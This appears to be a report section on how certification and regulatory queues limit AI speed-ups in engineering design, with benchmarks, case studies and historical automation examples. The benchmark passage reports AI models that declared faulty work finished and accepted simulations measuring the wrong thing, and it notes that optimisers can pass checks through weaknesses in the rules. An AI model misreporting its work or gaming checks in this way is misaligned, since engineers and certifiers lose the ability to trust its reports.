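No program can directly check that a spar will carry its loads safely. An engineer first has to turn that requirement into something measurable, such as a maximum stress in a particular region, and someone then has to write code that measures it correctly. Testing can often find mistakes in the code, but finding a mistake in the choice of measurement takes someone who understands the structure.

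Tan's own rule had a gap. It excluded a zone next to the clamped end of the spar, because calculated stress can keep rising near a rigid support as the elements get smaller, even if the real part would be fine. It did not exclude the other end, where the model applied the load through a second rigid connection, and the highest remaining stress appeared there. When Tan later looked only at the middle of the flange, the stress changed by just 0.2% between meshes. Tan kept the rule and the verdict, because changing a rule after seeing the result would defeat its purpose.

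That gap required some human attention but did not let a weak part through. Other gaps could let one through, such as the overstated fatigue strength of the bracket in the earlier liability example.

For recurring work, Tan derives a formula for whether AI with automatic checks gives better results than the existing process. Suppose the checks run correctly, and the designs they reject go to a fallback that works as well as engineers do now. The change in the share of satisfactory designs is then

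*a* × (*q* − *g*)

Here *a* is the share of AI designs that pass the checks, and *q* is the share of those jobs that engineers would have got wrong. The gap, *g*, is the share of passing designs that still fail the real requirement. As an invented example, suppose *a* is 80% and *q* is 5%. If *g* is 2%, the share of satisfactory designs rises by 2.4 percentage points. If *g* is 8%, it falls by the same amount.

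The gap can grow when software heavily optimises a design to pass the checks. An optimiser that tries thousands of shapes to find the lightest one that passes is more likely than an engineer drawing one sensible bracket to end up with a shape that passes only because of a weakness in the rules. Authorities may therefore have good reason to ask more questions about a heavily optimised design, even if its calculations are correct.

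### A stent and a jet engine

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The AI adjusted a computer model with about 1,650 values and could run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. It reduced the strain score for the stent's bends by 32%, for US$19 in model fees. Tosca, an established industrial optimiser, reduced the score by 10% from the same starting design, although the team notes that an expert might have got a better result from Tosca with different settings.

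The simulation left out crimping, in which a doctor or manufacturer squeezes the stent onto a balloon before it goes into the body. To see how much this mattered, the team put an earlier AI design through a fuller simulation. That design had improved the original score by 25%, but in the fuller simulation its strain was only 14% lower than the original stent's. (The two simulations also used different magnesium alloys, so the figures are not exactly comparable.)

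Damage at the stent's worst spot fell by 63%. But the score did not measure the share of metal above the damage threshold, which rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, or the force needed to crimp the stent, which rose by about 16%.

People had also written the simulation and defined which dimensions the AI could change. When Starostina and colleagues asked several language models to set up their own simulation of a simple bar, the weakest models reported success after accepting set-ups that measured the wrong thing. The stent's limits were "engineering choices rather than clinical criteria", and the design was tested only in simulation. No authority has approved it, and a manufacturer would need much more evidence before selling it.

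*Can AI build a jet engine?* (MIT News, 2026) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine, using AI as their main engineering tool. The winning team successfully fired its engine, with staff present to ensure safety.

Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, concluded that AI can substantially speed up this kind of engineering, but that manufacturing was still the slowest step. The students didn't need approval from an aviation authority, because a test engine on the ground does not require a type certificate, but they still had to wait for parts. A forecast that leaves out certification should therefore still allow time for manufacturing.

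### How well AI performs engineering tasks

The designs above came from systems that researchers had prepared for one job. Benchmarks give a broader picture because they set many tasks and count failures. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,301 tasks for 26 professional programs, covering areas such as mechanical design, simulation, manufacturing and electronics. They tested seven AI models on 306 of them. Automatic checks examined the finished files, so a model got no credit for a part that merely looked right.

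| Type of task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Build a model from a drawing | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Do a job in one named program | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Solve a problem with any software | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Improve a design within limits | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Choose a suitable program and use it | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Carry a job through several named programs | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| All tasks (out of 100) | 44.7 | 38.6 |

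These were the two best models. They scored 45.1 and 42.6 in mechanical design, but no model scored above 12.5 on preparing parts for machining. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

Jobs that involved several programs were the hardest, with only 6 successes in 168 attempts across all seven models. Much of the difficulty came from having to use particular programs in a particular order. On four of these jobs, the models failed all 28 attempts under that requirement, but succeeded in 13 of 28 when they could choose their own tools to reach the same result. A regulated manufacturer may be unable to allow that choice, because its validation evidence often applies only to particular software and methods.

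When the best models failed, they usually reported the faulty work as finished. This happened in 74% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one case, a model had cut a tiny fluid channel from the wrong face of a part. The figures imply that nearly half of the jobs Claude Opus 5 reported as finished, and more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's, were wrong. A signer therefore could not use the model's own report to decide which designs to check. Claude Opus 5 cost about $19 per task, so an engineer's checking time could easily cost more than the AI's work.

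AI does worse when it has to operate design software through the screen, the way a person would. Dong, Liu and colleagues tested this in *CADWorld* (2026) with 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free design program. The best AI agent completed 17.5% of the tasks, while an expert completed 87.0%. These scores are a poor guide to AI's overall design ability, because an agent can often write a program that creates the part instead, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for the wing spar.

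Other benchmarks now test whether a design would work:

- *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) covers 46 families of mechanism, from clamps to coin sorters, and tries them out in simulation.
- *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) uses stress analysis to check designs for 50 engineering briefs.
- Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ICLayout-Bench*, set 165 chip-layout tasks and score only the layouts that pass physical and functional checks.
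- *HWE-Bench* (2026) tests circuit-board schematics that AI creates from component datasheets. It describes current board design as still limited by its reliance on human expertise.

None of these benchmarks measures how many designs an authority would accept. Even a high score would leave the gap Tan describes, because a benchmark's checks may not cover everything an authority requires.

The stent and the wind foundation did much better than the *EngiWorld* scores would suggest, partly because people had already connected the software and defined the task. That preparation is worthwhile when a company can reuse it. For the wind foundation, it took three person-months, or roughly 500 hours. The same effort spread over 100 similar brackets would add five hours to each. A shipyard that designs one new platform every two years would have to save 500 hours on a single project to make up for the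 set-up, and might need to update it before the next one.

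## How to calculate the speed-up that certification still allows

An AI tool can make design many times faster and still bring the approved product forward by much less, because physical tests and the authority's review take as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share *p* of a project's time becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

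1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Here 1 − *p* is the part that takes as long as before, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the part that AI speeds up.

A hypothetical airliner programme lasts eight years, with three spent on design, two on writing compliance documents, and three on physical tests and authority review. If AI makes the design and document work ten times faster, *p* is five-eighths. Those five years shrink to six months and the programme takes 3.5 years, a 2.3-fold speed-up. Even if AI did both instantly, the three years of tests and review would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 2.7-fold.

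If AI sped up only the design, the programme would still take 5.3 years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. The total gain therefore depends heavily on whether AI can also write the compliance documents. Once AI does both, making the tools another ten times faster would save only about five months, less than cutting a year from the tests and review.

### Published figures on time and cost

The most complete figures cover the riskiest medical devices in the United States, such as pacemakers. In *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) combined trial registrations, approval records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a database of trial costs and interviews with nine experts. Development and approval take about 13 years on average. A company spends 60 months on prototypes, bench tests and animal tests before its first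 small study in patients. It starts the main trial 37 months later, applies for approval 42 months after that, and waits 17 months for the FDA.

If AI made the first 60 months ten times faster, the total would fall to about 8.6 years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. The actual gain would be smaller, because AI cannot speed up the animal tests in the same way. The 60-month figure is also the least reliable, since it rests on the experts' opinions alone. These devices are less than 1% of those the FDA approves each year, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the result to a blood-pressure monitor.

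A forecaster can easily put the wrong share into the formula, which needs a share of time rather than of cost. In the same study, the work before patient studies accounts for 38% of the time and 37% of the cash spent on a successful device. But most devices fail along the way, and once Sertkaya and colleagues add the cost of failures and of tying up capital, the early work's share of the cost rises to 85%. A forecaster who used 85% as the share of time would calculate a maximum speed-up of 6.7-fold instead of 1.6-fold.

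For the EU, the 58% of certification time that IPN attributes to manufacturers can go into the same formula.

| Case | Part that AI speeds up | Share of the time | Gain if ten times faster | Gain if instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented airliner | Design and compliance documents | 62.5% | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| High-risk medical device, US, whole development | Work before patient studies | 38% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
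| Medical device, EU, certification only | The manufacturer's part | 58% | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |

Eight years is a realistic total for airliners. According to Siemens, which sells engineering software, Boeing's 787 took that long from application to certificate. How much of that time is fixed is much less certain. The Stanford professor Juan Alonso told the journalist Button (2022) that manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the required manoeuvres. His estimate is plausible, although he wants simulation to replace many of these flights. Ground tests and the authority's review add more time, though some of this work overlaps. Xie, Briceno and colleagues put the number of tests for a new airliner at about 4,000, with another 16,000 demonstrations and inspections, but one cannot infer from these counts how long the work delays the certificate. The maximum speed-up would be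 5.3-fold if the fixed part of the eight years were only 18 months, and 1.6-fold if it were five years. A forecast for airliners should give a range at least that wide.

The best cost figures for aircraft are military and fairly old. In *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (2004), RAND, an American research organisation, used actual cost reports to find that testing the complete system took an average of 21% of development cost for aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. These tests cover performance as well as safety, and the figures leave out tests of individual components. RAND also found no clear trend in the share over 20 to 30 years. Simulation had made individual tests cheaper, but aircraft had become more complex and test programmes had grown. *Digital Transformation of Verification Process for Faster Aircraft Certification*, a paid advertisement in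 Air & Space Forces Magazine, states that certification costs more than design. It promotes better ways of managing verification, so its claim deserves little weight.

Figures for avionics software are plentiful but weak. AFuzion, which sells certification advice, says the older standard DO-178B added 20% to 40% to initial development costs. That would make certification 17% to 29% of the new total. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-checking tool, repeats second-hand estimates that an engineer produces 3 to 12 lines of the most critical software per day, at about $100 a line. These estimates don't fit together well, because at three lines a day an engineer would cost $300 a day, which is too little for the United States.

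*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates, based on its authors' experience, that writing, debugging and reviewing the detailed tests takes two days for each function in the code. At that rate, a program with 2,000 functions would need 4,000 working days, or about 16 years of one engineer's time. Twenty engineers sharing the work could finish in under a year. The paper proposes automating these tests, so its estimate may be too high.

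Measurements of certification's share of the budget are hard to find for lightly regulated products, probably because no outside body handles the file. In *Cost of developing a new aircraft*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, an anonymous engineer puts the cost of developing a microlight or homebuilt aircraft at £100,000 to £250,000. The engineer multiplies this by roughly ten for each of four steps up to a combat aircraft, and applies the same factor to design, building, flight tests and certification. If this rule of thumb is right, certification costs vastly more for an airliner than for a microlight but takes up much the same share of the budget.

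A forecaster can get a better estimate by timing the maker's own tests. Suppose a power drill takes six months to design, two to test and one to document. Making the design and documentation ten times faster cuts the total from nine months to 2.7, a 3.3-fold speed-up. The drill gains more than the airliner because nobody outside the company has to review it, but testing still limits the speed-up because the motor has to run for two months.

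### Why engineer hours can fall faster than calendar time

Engineers spend few hours on design in many of the months before approval. A fatigue rig can run unattended overnight, and a file can wait in an authority's queue while the engineers who wrote it work on something else. The table adds hypothetical figures for engineer hours to the airliner example.

| Stage | Years before AI | Years with AI | Engineer hours before AI | Engineer hours with AI |
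|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Compliance documents | 2 | 0.2 | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| Tests and authority review | 3 | 3 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 8 | 3.5 | 800,000 | 152,000 |

The time falls by 56% and the hours by 81%. If signers' checks kept the hours for compliance documents at 80,000, the total would be 200,000 hours, which is still a cut of 75%.

Certification may therefore slow product release considerably but do little to prevent job losses. The company also needs fewer design hours from the start of the programme, years before the authority approves the first AI-designed aircraft. To keep all its engineers busy, it would have to run more than five times as many programmes. Without certification, cheaper design might lead to that many new products. But if authorities can approve only a few more aircraft a year than now, they limit the extra work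 that might have saved the jobs.

Two facts qualify this conclusion. Tests employ many people who are not designers, including technicians, pilots and, for medical devices, clinicians. Patient studies account for 60% of the cash cost in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate, and faster design tools do not reduce the work those studies require.

Companies also keep paying people while they wait. Sertkaya and colleagues put the FDA stage at 11% of the time but only 3% of the cost, which excludes the company's running costs during the review. They cite an earlier survey of 204 mostly small device companies that included those costs and put the stage at about 20% of the total. A large manufacturer can move most of its engineers to other projects during the review, but a small company with one product has no other project for them and needs them to answer the FDA's questions.

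### What happens when applications outrun reviewers

Amdahl's law treats the authority's review as a fixed number of months, but the review will take longer if AI lets manufacturers submit more applications to the same reviewers. In the simplest model of a queue, applications arrive at random, one team handles them in order, and the time each one needs varies randomly. The average number of months from submission to decision is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both rates in applications per month. The table assumes a team that can handle ten applications a month.

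| Applications per month | Average time to a decision | Files in the system on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing applications by 19%, from 8 to 9.5, makes the wait four times as long. Real authorities have several teams and can put urgent cases first, so the numbers will differ, but waits still rise steeply as any such system nears its capacity. Poor files also add work. If the team has to review one file in four twice, eight applications take as much work as ten, which leaves no spare capacity.

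A queue could undo most of the speed-up in the airliner example. Suppose the authority's review takes one of the three fixed years, and a rush of applications makes it four times as long. The programme then takes 6.5 years instead of 3.5, and the speed-up over the original eight years falls from 2.3-fold to 1.2-fold.

England's Building Safety Regulator has had this problem since 2023, when developers of tall residential buildings began to need its approval before starting construction. The approval step works the same way for a block of flats as for a factory product. In August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, according to Housing Today (2026), against a legal limit of 12. A new unit then took over these cases and nearly halved the time within a year.

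Applications kept arriving faster than the Building Safety Regulator could close them. In the 12 weeks to 29 March 2026, it received 769 applications for all types of work and closed 610 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) gives 740 new applications and 621 closures from 9 February to 1 May, with 1,367 cases still open. Nearly half of those closures (298) were applications that were invalid or withdrawn by the applicant, so weak applications were a large part of the regulator's workload.

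From April to June, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) closed applications for new buildings almost as fast as they arrived, receiving 57 and closing 54. Developers then rushed to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October. *Building control approval application data* (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) lists 17 applications in July, 34 in August, 64 in September and 6 in October. These monthly figures appear to cover only new buildings and conversions, since refurbishment applications alone arrive at about 39 a week.

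By 1 November the regulator had 183 of these cases open, up from 138 in June, and had decided 42 in 12 weeks. At that pace, it would need a year to decide them all, although applicants will withdraw some and the October lull will help. The median approval time was only 20 weeks, but it covers only decided cases, so it does not yet reflect most of the September rush. A forecaster should look at open cases and monthly decisions as well as published approval times.

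In the same data, the regulator reports that well-prepared applications progress around 50% faster. Part of the difference may arise because simpler buildings are easier to document. Still, AI could shorten the queue if it produced complete, consistent files, or lengthen it if it mainly made weak applications easier to submit.

EU medical devices are a less clear case. The gap between applications and certificates peaked at about 18,000 in June 2025 and fell to just under 15,000 by February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. Some notified bodies changed how they count, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. The wait for a contract was less than two months in 65% of cases and more than six months in about 6%. Lack of staff accounted for only about 6% of the reasons for refusing applications.

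Output has nevertheless been flat. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) reports that the total number of certificates doubled in 2024 and grew by 45% in 2025. The notified bodies added about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. Their assessment staff grew by only 0.2% in the second half of 2025, to the equivalent of 4,897 full-time people, according to a survey that winter by the Austrian National Public Health Institute. A system at full capacity would produce this pattern, but so would manufacturers who were slow to send complete files. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

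Better data may be slow to come, because about 70% of notified bodies have no system that can report how long certification takes or what it costs.

Each European notified body also has its own queue. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, shows that two of the association's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates and 33 had each issued fewer than 300. A manufacturer's wait may depend heavily on which body it chooses.

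### Common errors in these estimates

Many estimates add up stages that overlap. If the airliner's compliance documents took two years but engineers wrote them all during the three years of tests and review, the programme would last six years instead of eight. Writing the documents faster would then save no time. With design ten times faster, the programme would take 3.3 years, a 1.8-fold speed-up instead of 2.3-fold.

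Development and certification steps normally overlap. Sertkaya and colleagues found that the main trial of a high-risk device lasts 57 months on average, but companies apply for approval after 42. In avionics, *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application* (Kesseler and van de Sluis, 1998) describes verification that ran alongside development throughout. The customer was still changing the requirements while engineers wrote and integrated the code, so the team built tools to repeat its checks with little effort. A forecaster therefore needs to find the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it, and apply Amdahl's law to that chain.

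Another error is to count redesign time as certification time, which would be easy to do with the 737 MAX 7. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a certification test flight, killing all four people on board. Gulfstream received the certificate in September 2012, about a year later than planned. Button reports that accident investigators concluded Gulfstream had not checked its target take-off speeds by simulation, which could have revealed the danger. Better analysis before the flight might have saved lives and avoided much of the year's delay. If one of the three fixed years in the airliner example were really redesign that better tools could prevent, the maximum speed-up would be 4-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

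Clearer rules could also prevent some rework. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) analysed survey responses from 292 people who worked on aviation software in the United States. 79% thought that regulatory audits were about the right length. Many more complained about the written guidance, which the researchers linked to major delays and unnecessary spending. These are opinions from the 1990s, but they suggest that measuring only the length of audits would miss some of the delay and expense that certification causes.

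Estimates that cover only the first certificate also leave out later changes. About 30% of EU medical device applications up to February 2026 were for changes to existing certificates. Sertkaya and colleagues exclude such changes from their cost estimate. Some flight software checks are repeated with every release. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation saves about a person-month per release by using mathematical proof for one such check.

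AI could make these recurring approvals more important by making improvements easier to design. Suppose an improvement to a device takes two months to design and four to approve. Instant design would cut the total from six months to four, so a company that makes one change at a time could release only 1.5 times as many improvements per year. It could instead combine ten AI-designed changes in one application. That would spread the cost of the approval, but the first change to be ready would have to wait for the other nine.

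## What earlier automation in regulated sectors shows

Estimates of how much certification slows AI depend on assumptions about which steps will stay slow. Earlier automation offers a partial check on these assumptions, because engineers in regulated industries have been automating work with computers since the 1950s. They often adopted a new tool within a few years of when it first worked well, sometimes without needing an authority's permission. They usually took much longer to drop the tests and human checks around the tool, only partly because of approval rules.

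### Choosing comparison cases

A forecaster who searches for slow automation in regulated industries will find many examples but miss tools that spread without resistance, such as computer-aided design. A fair comparison includes these tools, as well as cases where automation eliminated jobs and cases where it did not.

Three dates matter for each case: when the tool first became useful, when an authority first accepted it, and when most of the industry used it. The last date is usually a rough estimate. Some tools never needed approval of their own, which is also useful evidence.

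Automation of design work should also be considered separately from automation of operating work. Engineers can check and redo a calculation before anyone depends on the product, but a flight crew cannot redo a landing. An airline also pays its cockpit crew for every flight, whereas a manufacturer pays for a stress analysis once per design. AI that designs hardware is closer to earlier design tools, so the design-tool cases deserve more weight.

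### Structural analysis and computer-aided design

Finite element analysis divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates how loads pass between them. A team that included Boeing engineers published a founding paper on the method in 1956. NASA's program NASTRAN made it widely available from around 1970, and by the 1980s it was routine in aircraft design.

No authority had to approve finite element analysis before aircraft manufacturers used it. The US rule for airliner strength, which dates from the 1960s, names no specific technique and accepts analysis where experience has shown it to be reliable. Manufacturers could use finite elements freely for design, and could rely on them for compliance evidence as their test results accumulated.

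Certification still included the large physical tests. In February 2006, fifty years after the founding paper, Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke. The wing failed slightly below the required load, which is 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Airbus strengthened the wing and, instead of breaking a second one, used calculations corrected with the test data to show that it now complied.

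Computer-aided design spread through aerospace from the 1970s. Boeing designed the 777, which the FAA certified in 1995, entirely in three dimensions on computers, without most of the full-size mock-ups that earlier airliners had needed. Certification did not obstruct this change, because regulators assess the design data and have little interest in how engineers produced them.

This case also has the clearest job losses in design work. The United States had roughly 300,000 drafters in the early 1990s and has about 200,000 now, although changes in official definitions make the comparison imprecise. The number of mechanical engineers rose over the same period. No certification rule required a drafter, so companies could cut those jobs as soon as the software was good enough.

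### The Sleipner A platform

In August 1991 the builder Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. A wall cracked, water poured in and the base sank. According to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the impact registered 3.0 on the Richter scale and the total loss was about $700 million.

The base had 24 cells, and the wall failed at a tricell, a triangular concrete section where cells meet. SINTEF traced the failure to an inaccurate finite element model that underestimated the shear stresses by 47%, so the real stresses were nearly twice the calculated ones. The owner, Statoil, had also identified design errors as the cause by October, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

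*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to both the software user's bad analysis and a poor arrangement of the steel reinforcement. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if certain steel bars had been half a metre longer. Norwegian Contractors ran its own inquiry and tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

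Finite element analysis could have revealed the weakness. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the depth of about 65 metres at which it did fail. The accident is therefore evidence about how people used the method rather than whether it worked.

Engineers kept using computer analysis. The 1997 paper recommended more teaching of basic structural mechanics and better coordination between early design work and the full analysis. Both would help engineers notice implausible results, a skill licensing boards now want from engineers who use AI.

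### Code generators for flight software

Code generators turn diagrams of flight-control functions into programs, so engineers don't have to write the code by hand. Airbus was using its own code generator by around 1990.

A supplier could skip the review of generated code only if the generator was qualified, and qualified generators became available around 2000. The software company Esterel Technologies later announced that aviation authorities had qualified its generator for the most critical flight software on more than 25 aircraft programmes, according to Electronic Specifier's *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*.

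AdaCore, which sells code generators, writes in its *Code Generation Whitepaper* that when a generator is qualified at the highest level, engineers verify the diagram and the finished application but do not separately verify the generated code. In this case, an approval rule gave suppliers a practical way to drop a human check.

The same rules led to a different outcome for compilers, which turn a program into instructions for the processor. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that suppliers rarely qualify compilers because it takes too much effort, and that they check the compiler's output instead. So even where the rules allow suppliers to drop a check, whether they do can depend on how much effort it takes to qualify the tool.

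Any effect of code generators on jobs is hard to separate from the growth of the software itself. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) charts a steep rise in onboard software from the Airbus A300 to the A380. By 2018, verification accounted for about 70% of Airbus's software development costs, and its share was still rising, according to *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018).

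### Proof in place of some software tests

A formal proof shows mathematically that software meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers, whereas a test runs the software on only selected inputs. Lockheed Martin used proof tools on the control software of its C-130J military transport from 1997, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems.

Airbus replaced tests of individual functions, the small units that make up a program, with proofs. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, date the industrial use of this technique to 2002, only a few years after their first research results. An engineer writes a function's requirements in formal logic and then writes the function. A proof tool tries to prove that the function meets them, and the engineer examines anything it cannot prove.

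The software standard of the time, DO-178B, did not provide for replacing tests with proof. Airbus worked with the authorities to get proof accepted as an alternative method, and Moy and Ledinot report that it replaced some tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. The A380 received its certificate in 2006. In late 2011, the revised standard, DO-178C, gave all suppliers a recognised way to use proof in place of tests.

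Approval therefore delayed Airbus very little. A smaller supplier that could not afford to negotiate its own method might have waited nine years longer. But even at Airbus, adoption remained limited after the rule changed. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues gave three reasons: engineers still wrote their designs informally, the testing systems did not work with formal methods, and the tools did not exchange data well. Engineers had to spend much of their time preparing inputs for the proof tools.

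The tools were also still maturing. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) describes a 2010–2017 partnership to replace Airbus's ageing proof tool and automate more of the proofs. Airbus then built its own design languages and connected them to the new tools. Brahmi and colleagues originally aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. They were confident of halving it on two projects, but had no definite productivity measurements yet.

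Engineers still wrote the formal requirements, justified the assumptions behind each proof, tested how the functions worked together, and looked for code that could never run. A proof cannot show that the requirement itself was right, and Moy and Ledinot note that errors in software already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code.

The savings could also take time to appear. Dassault Aviation saved a person-month per release only from the second release onward, because setting up the proof took as long as the manual check it replaced.

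### Simulated crash tests

By the mid-1980s engineers could simulate a whole car hitting a wall. In 1988 the FAA adopted its current crash rule for airliner seats, which accepts analysis based on tests of a similar seat. The agency did not publish detailed guidance on validating a computer model for this purpose until 2003.

Those 15 years show that permission in principle may have little effect until makers and authorities agree on what counts as good evidence. Computers were also much slower in 1988, so the lack of guidance was not the only cause of the delay. Seat makers now use simulation mainly for variants of seats they have already crash-tested.

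Bus makers have had a broader permission since 2005, when the United Nations rule on bus rollovers began letting them submit a computer simulation instead of tipping over a complete vehicle. The maker has to support the model with tests of real parts, and the testing service has to accept it. Even a new design may not need a full-scale test.

Physical testing can persist even without an approval step. Carmakers in the United States certify crash safety themselves, so they could rely heavily on simulation without asking anyone. They still crash real prototypes, partly because the government buys cars and crashes them after they go on sale. A failed test could lead to a recall, and a weak design could lead to lawsuits.

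### The airliner's third crew member

The flight engineer sat behind the pilots and monitored the engines, fuel, hydraulics and cabin pressure. In 1948 US regulators required one on all transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The DC-6 had entered service a year earlier with a cockpit designed for two people.

*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) contains the best record of what followed, a chronology. The weight rule required three crew members on the first large American jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, although their military versions had no third crew position. In 1965 the FAA replaced the rule with an assessment of crew workload. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

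Approval did not settle the 737's crew size. United Airlines' pilots wanted a third crew member, and in 1970 a federal arbitration panel ruled that United had to provide one for the length of the next union contract. A year later an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the same model with two, citing Hawaii's light traffic and good weather. Another arbitrator required three crew members at Wien, an Alaska-based airline, where a dispute over removing the third led to a strike from 1977 to 1979. United did not move to two until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

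*Aviation's Safeguard*, from the pilots' union ALPA, gives a somewhat different history. It says Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy, which it presents as a safety measure. The chronology is more specific about the certificate and the arbitration rulings, so it is probably more reliable on who required what.

When the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, the union objected again. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, he did so after a deal with the union averted a walkout. McLucas and his colleagues on the task force spent four months on the crew-size question, held ten days of hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

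The task force unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. It expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, if certification confirmed it. By then two-pilot jets had been flying in the United States for about 15 years. In 1980 they made up 24% of the scheduled airline fleet and handled 42% of passenger departures, with a safety record at least as good as that of jets with three-person crews. The task force therefore had far more operating evidence than a regulator usually has for a new technology.

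Flight engineers then disappeared as airlines retired the older aircraft. The Dallas Morning News' *As 727s retire, so do their flight engineers* (2002) reports that flight engineers fell from about 25% of flight crews to 1% or 2% in some twenty years. The starting figure is plausible, since flight engineers would have filled about 28% of cockpit seats if three people flew 76% of the aircraft and two flew the rest. A careers adviser told the newspaper that the decline was due to the cost of a third crew member.

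Licence figures gave little sign that the flight engineer's job was about to disappear. *U.S. Civil Airmen Statistics* (Carter, 1988) lists 38,294 active flight engineer certificates in 1981 and 49,328 in 1987, an increase of 29%. Airline transport pilot certificates rose by 30% over the same period. Many new airline pilots began in the flight engineer's seat, so the certificates probably reflected airline hiring more than the future of the job.

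### AI in radiology

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, soon paid extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using such systems on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. A large US study in 2015 found that the systems did not make diagnosis more accurate.

Radiologists still read the mammograms, as US law requires. But the law was hardly the main obstacle to replacing them then, because the software wasn't good enough.

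Newer AI is much better, and approvals have come quickly. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had about 1,250 entries in mid-2025, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. By early 2026 it had more than 1,000 for radiology alone. Most of these products detect one kind of abnormality, take measurements or move urgent scans up the queue, and a doctor still makes the diagnosis.

Demand for radiologists has held up. US training programmes offered about 1,200 diagnostic radiology positions in 2025, a record, and average pay was above $500,000. The Royal College of Radiologists reported in 2025 that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. Doctors order more scans each year, and interpreting them is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists in a Vancouver study spent about 36% of their time on it.

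Authorities have already approved some AI that works without a doctor reading the image. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, and in 2022 a product that autonomously reports normal chest X-rays received European certification. Neither has displaced many specialists. Even after approval, hospitals have to decide who pays for such a system, who is liable for a missed diagnosis, and how it fits into their work.

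### How the cases compare

The dates in the table are approximate, especially those for general use.

| Case | First useful | First accepted | General use | What people still did | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite element analysis | 1956 | No separate approval | 1980s | Set up and checked models, ran strength tests | No clear effect |
| Computer-aided design | 1970s | No separate approval | 1990s | Made and approved design decisions | Drafters down by about a third, engineers up |
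| Qualified code generators | About 1990, before qualification | About 2000 | 2000s, for control software | Verified diagrams, tested the finished software | Hidden by growth in software |
| Proof instead of unit tests | 2002 | 2006 by special agreement, 2011 in the standard | Not by 2018 | Wrote requirements, justified assumptions, ran other tests | No clear effect |
| Simulated seat crash tests | 1980s | 1988 in principle, 2003 with guidance | Mainly for variants | Crash-tested the original seat | No clear effect |
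| Two-pilot jets | 1965 | 1965 | Almost all US airliners by 2002 | Two pilots flew the aircraft | Flight engineers almost gone |
| AI for radiology | 1990s | 1998 | About 2008, for mammograms | Made the diagnosis | Shortage of radiologists in 2025 |

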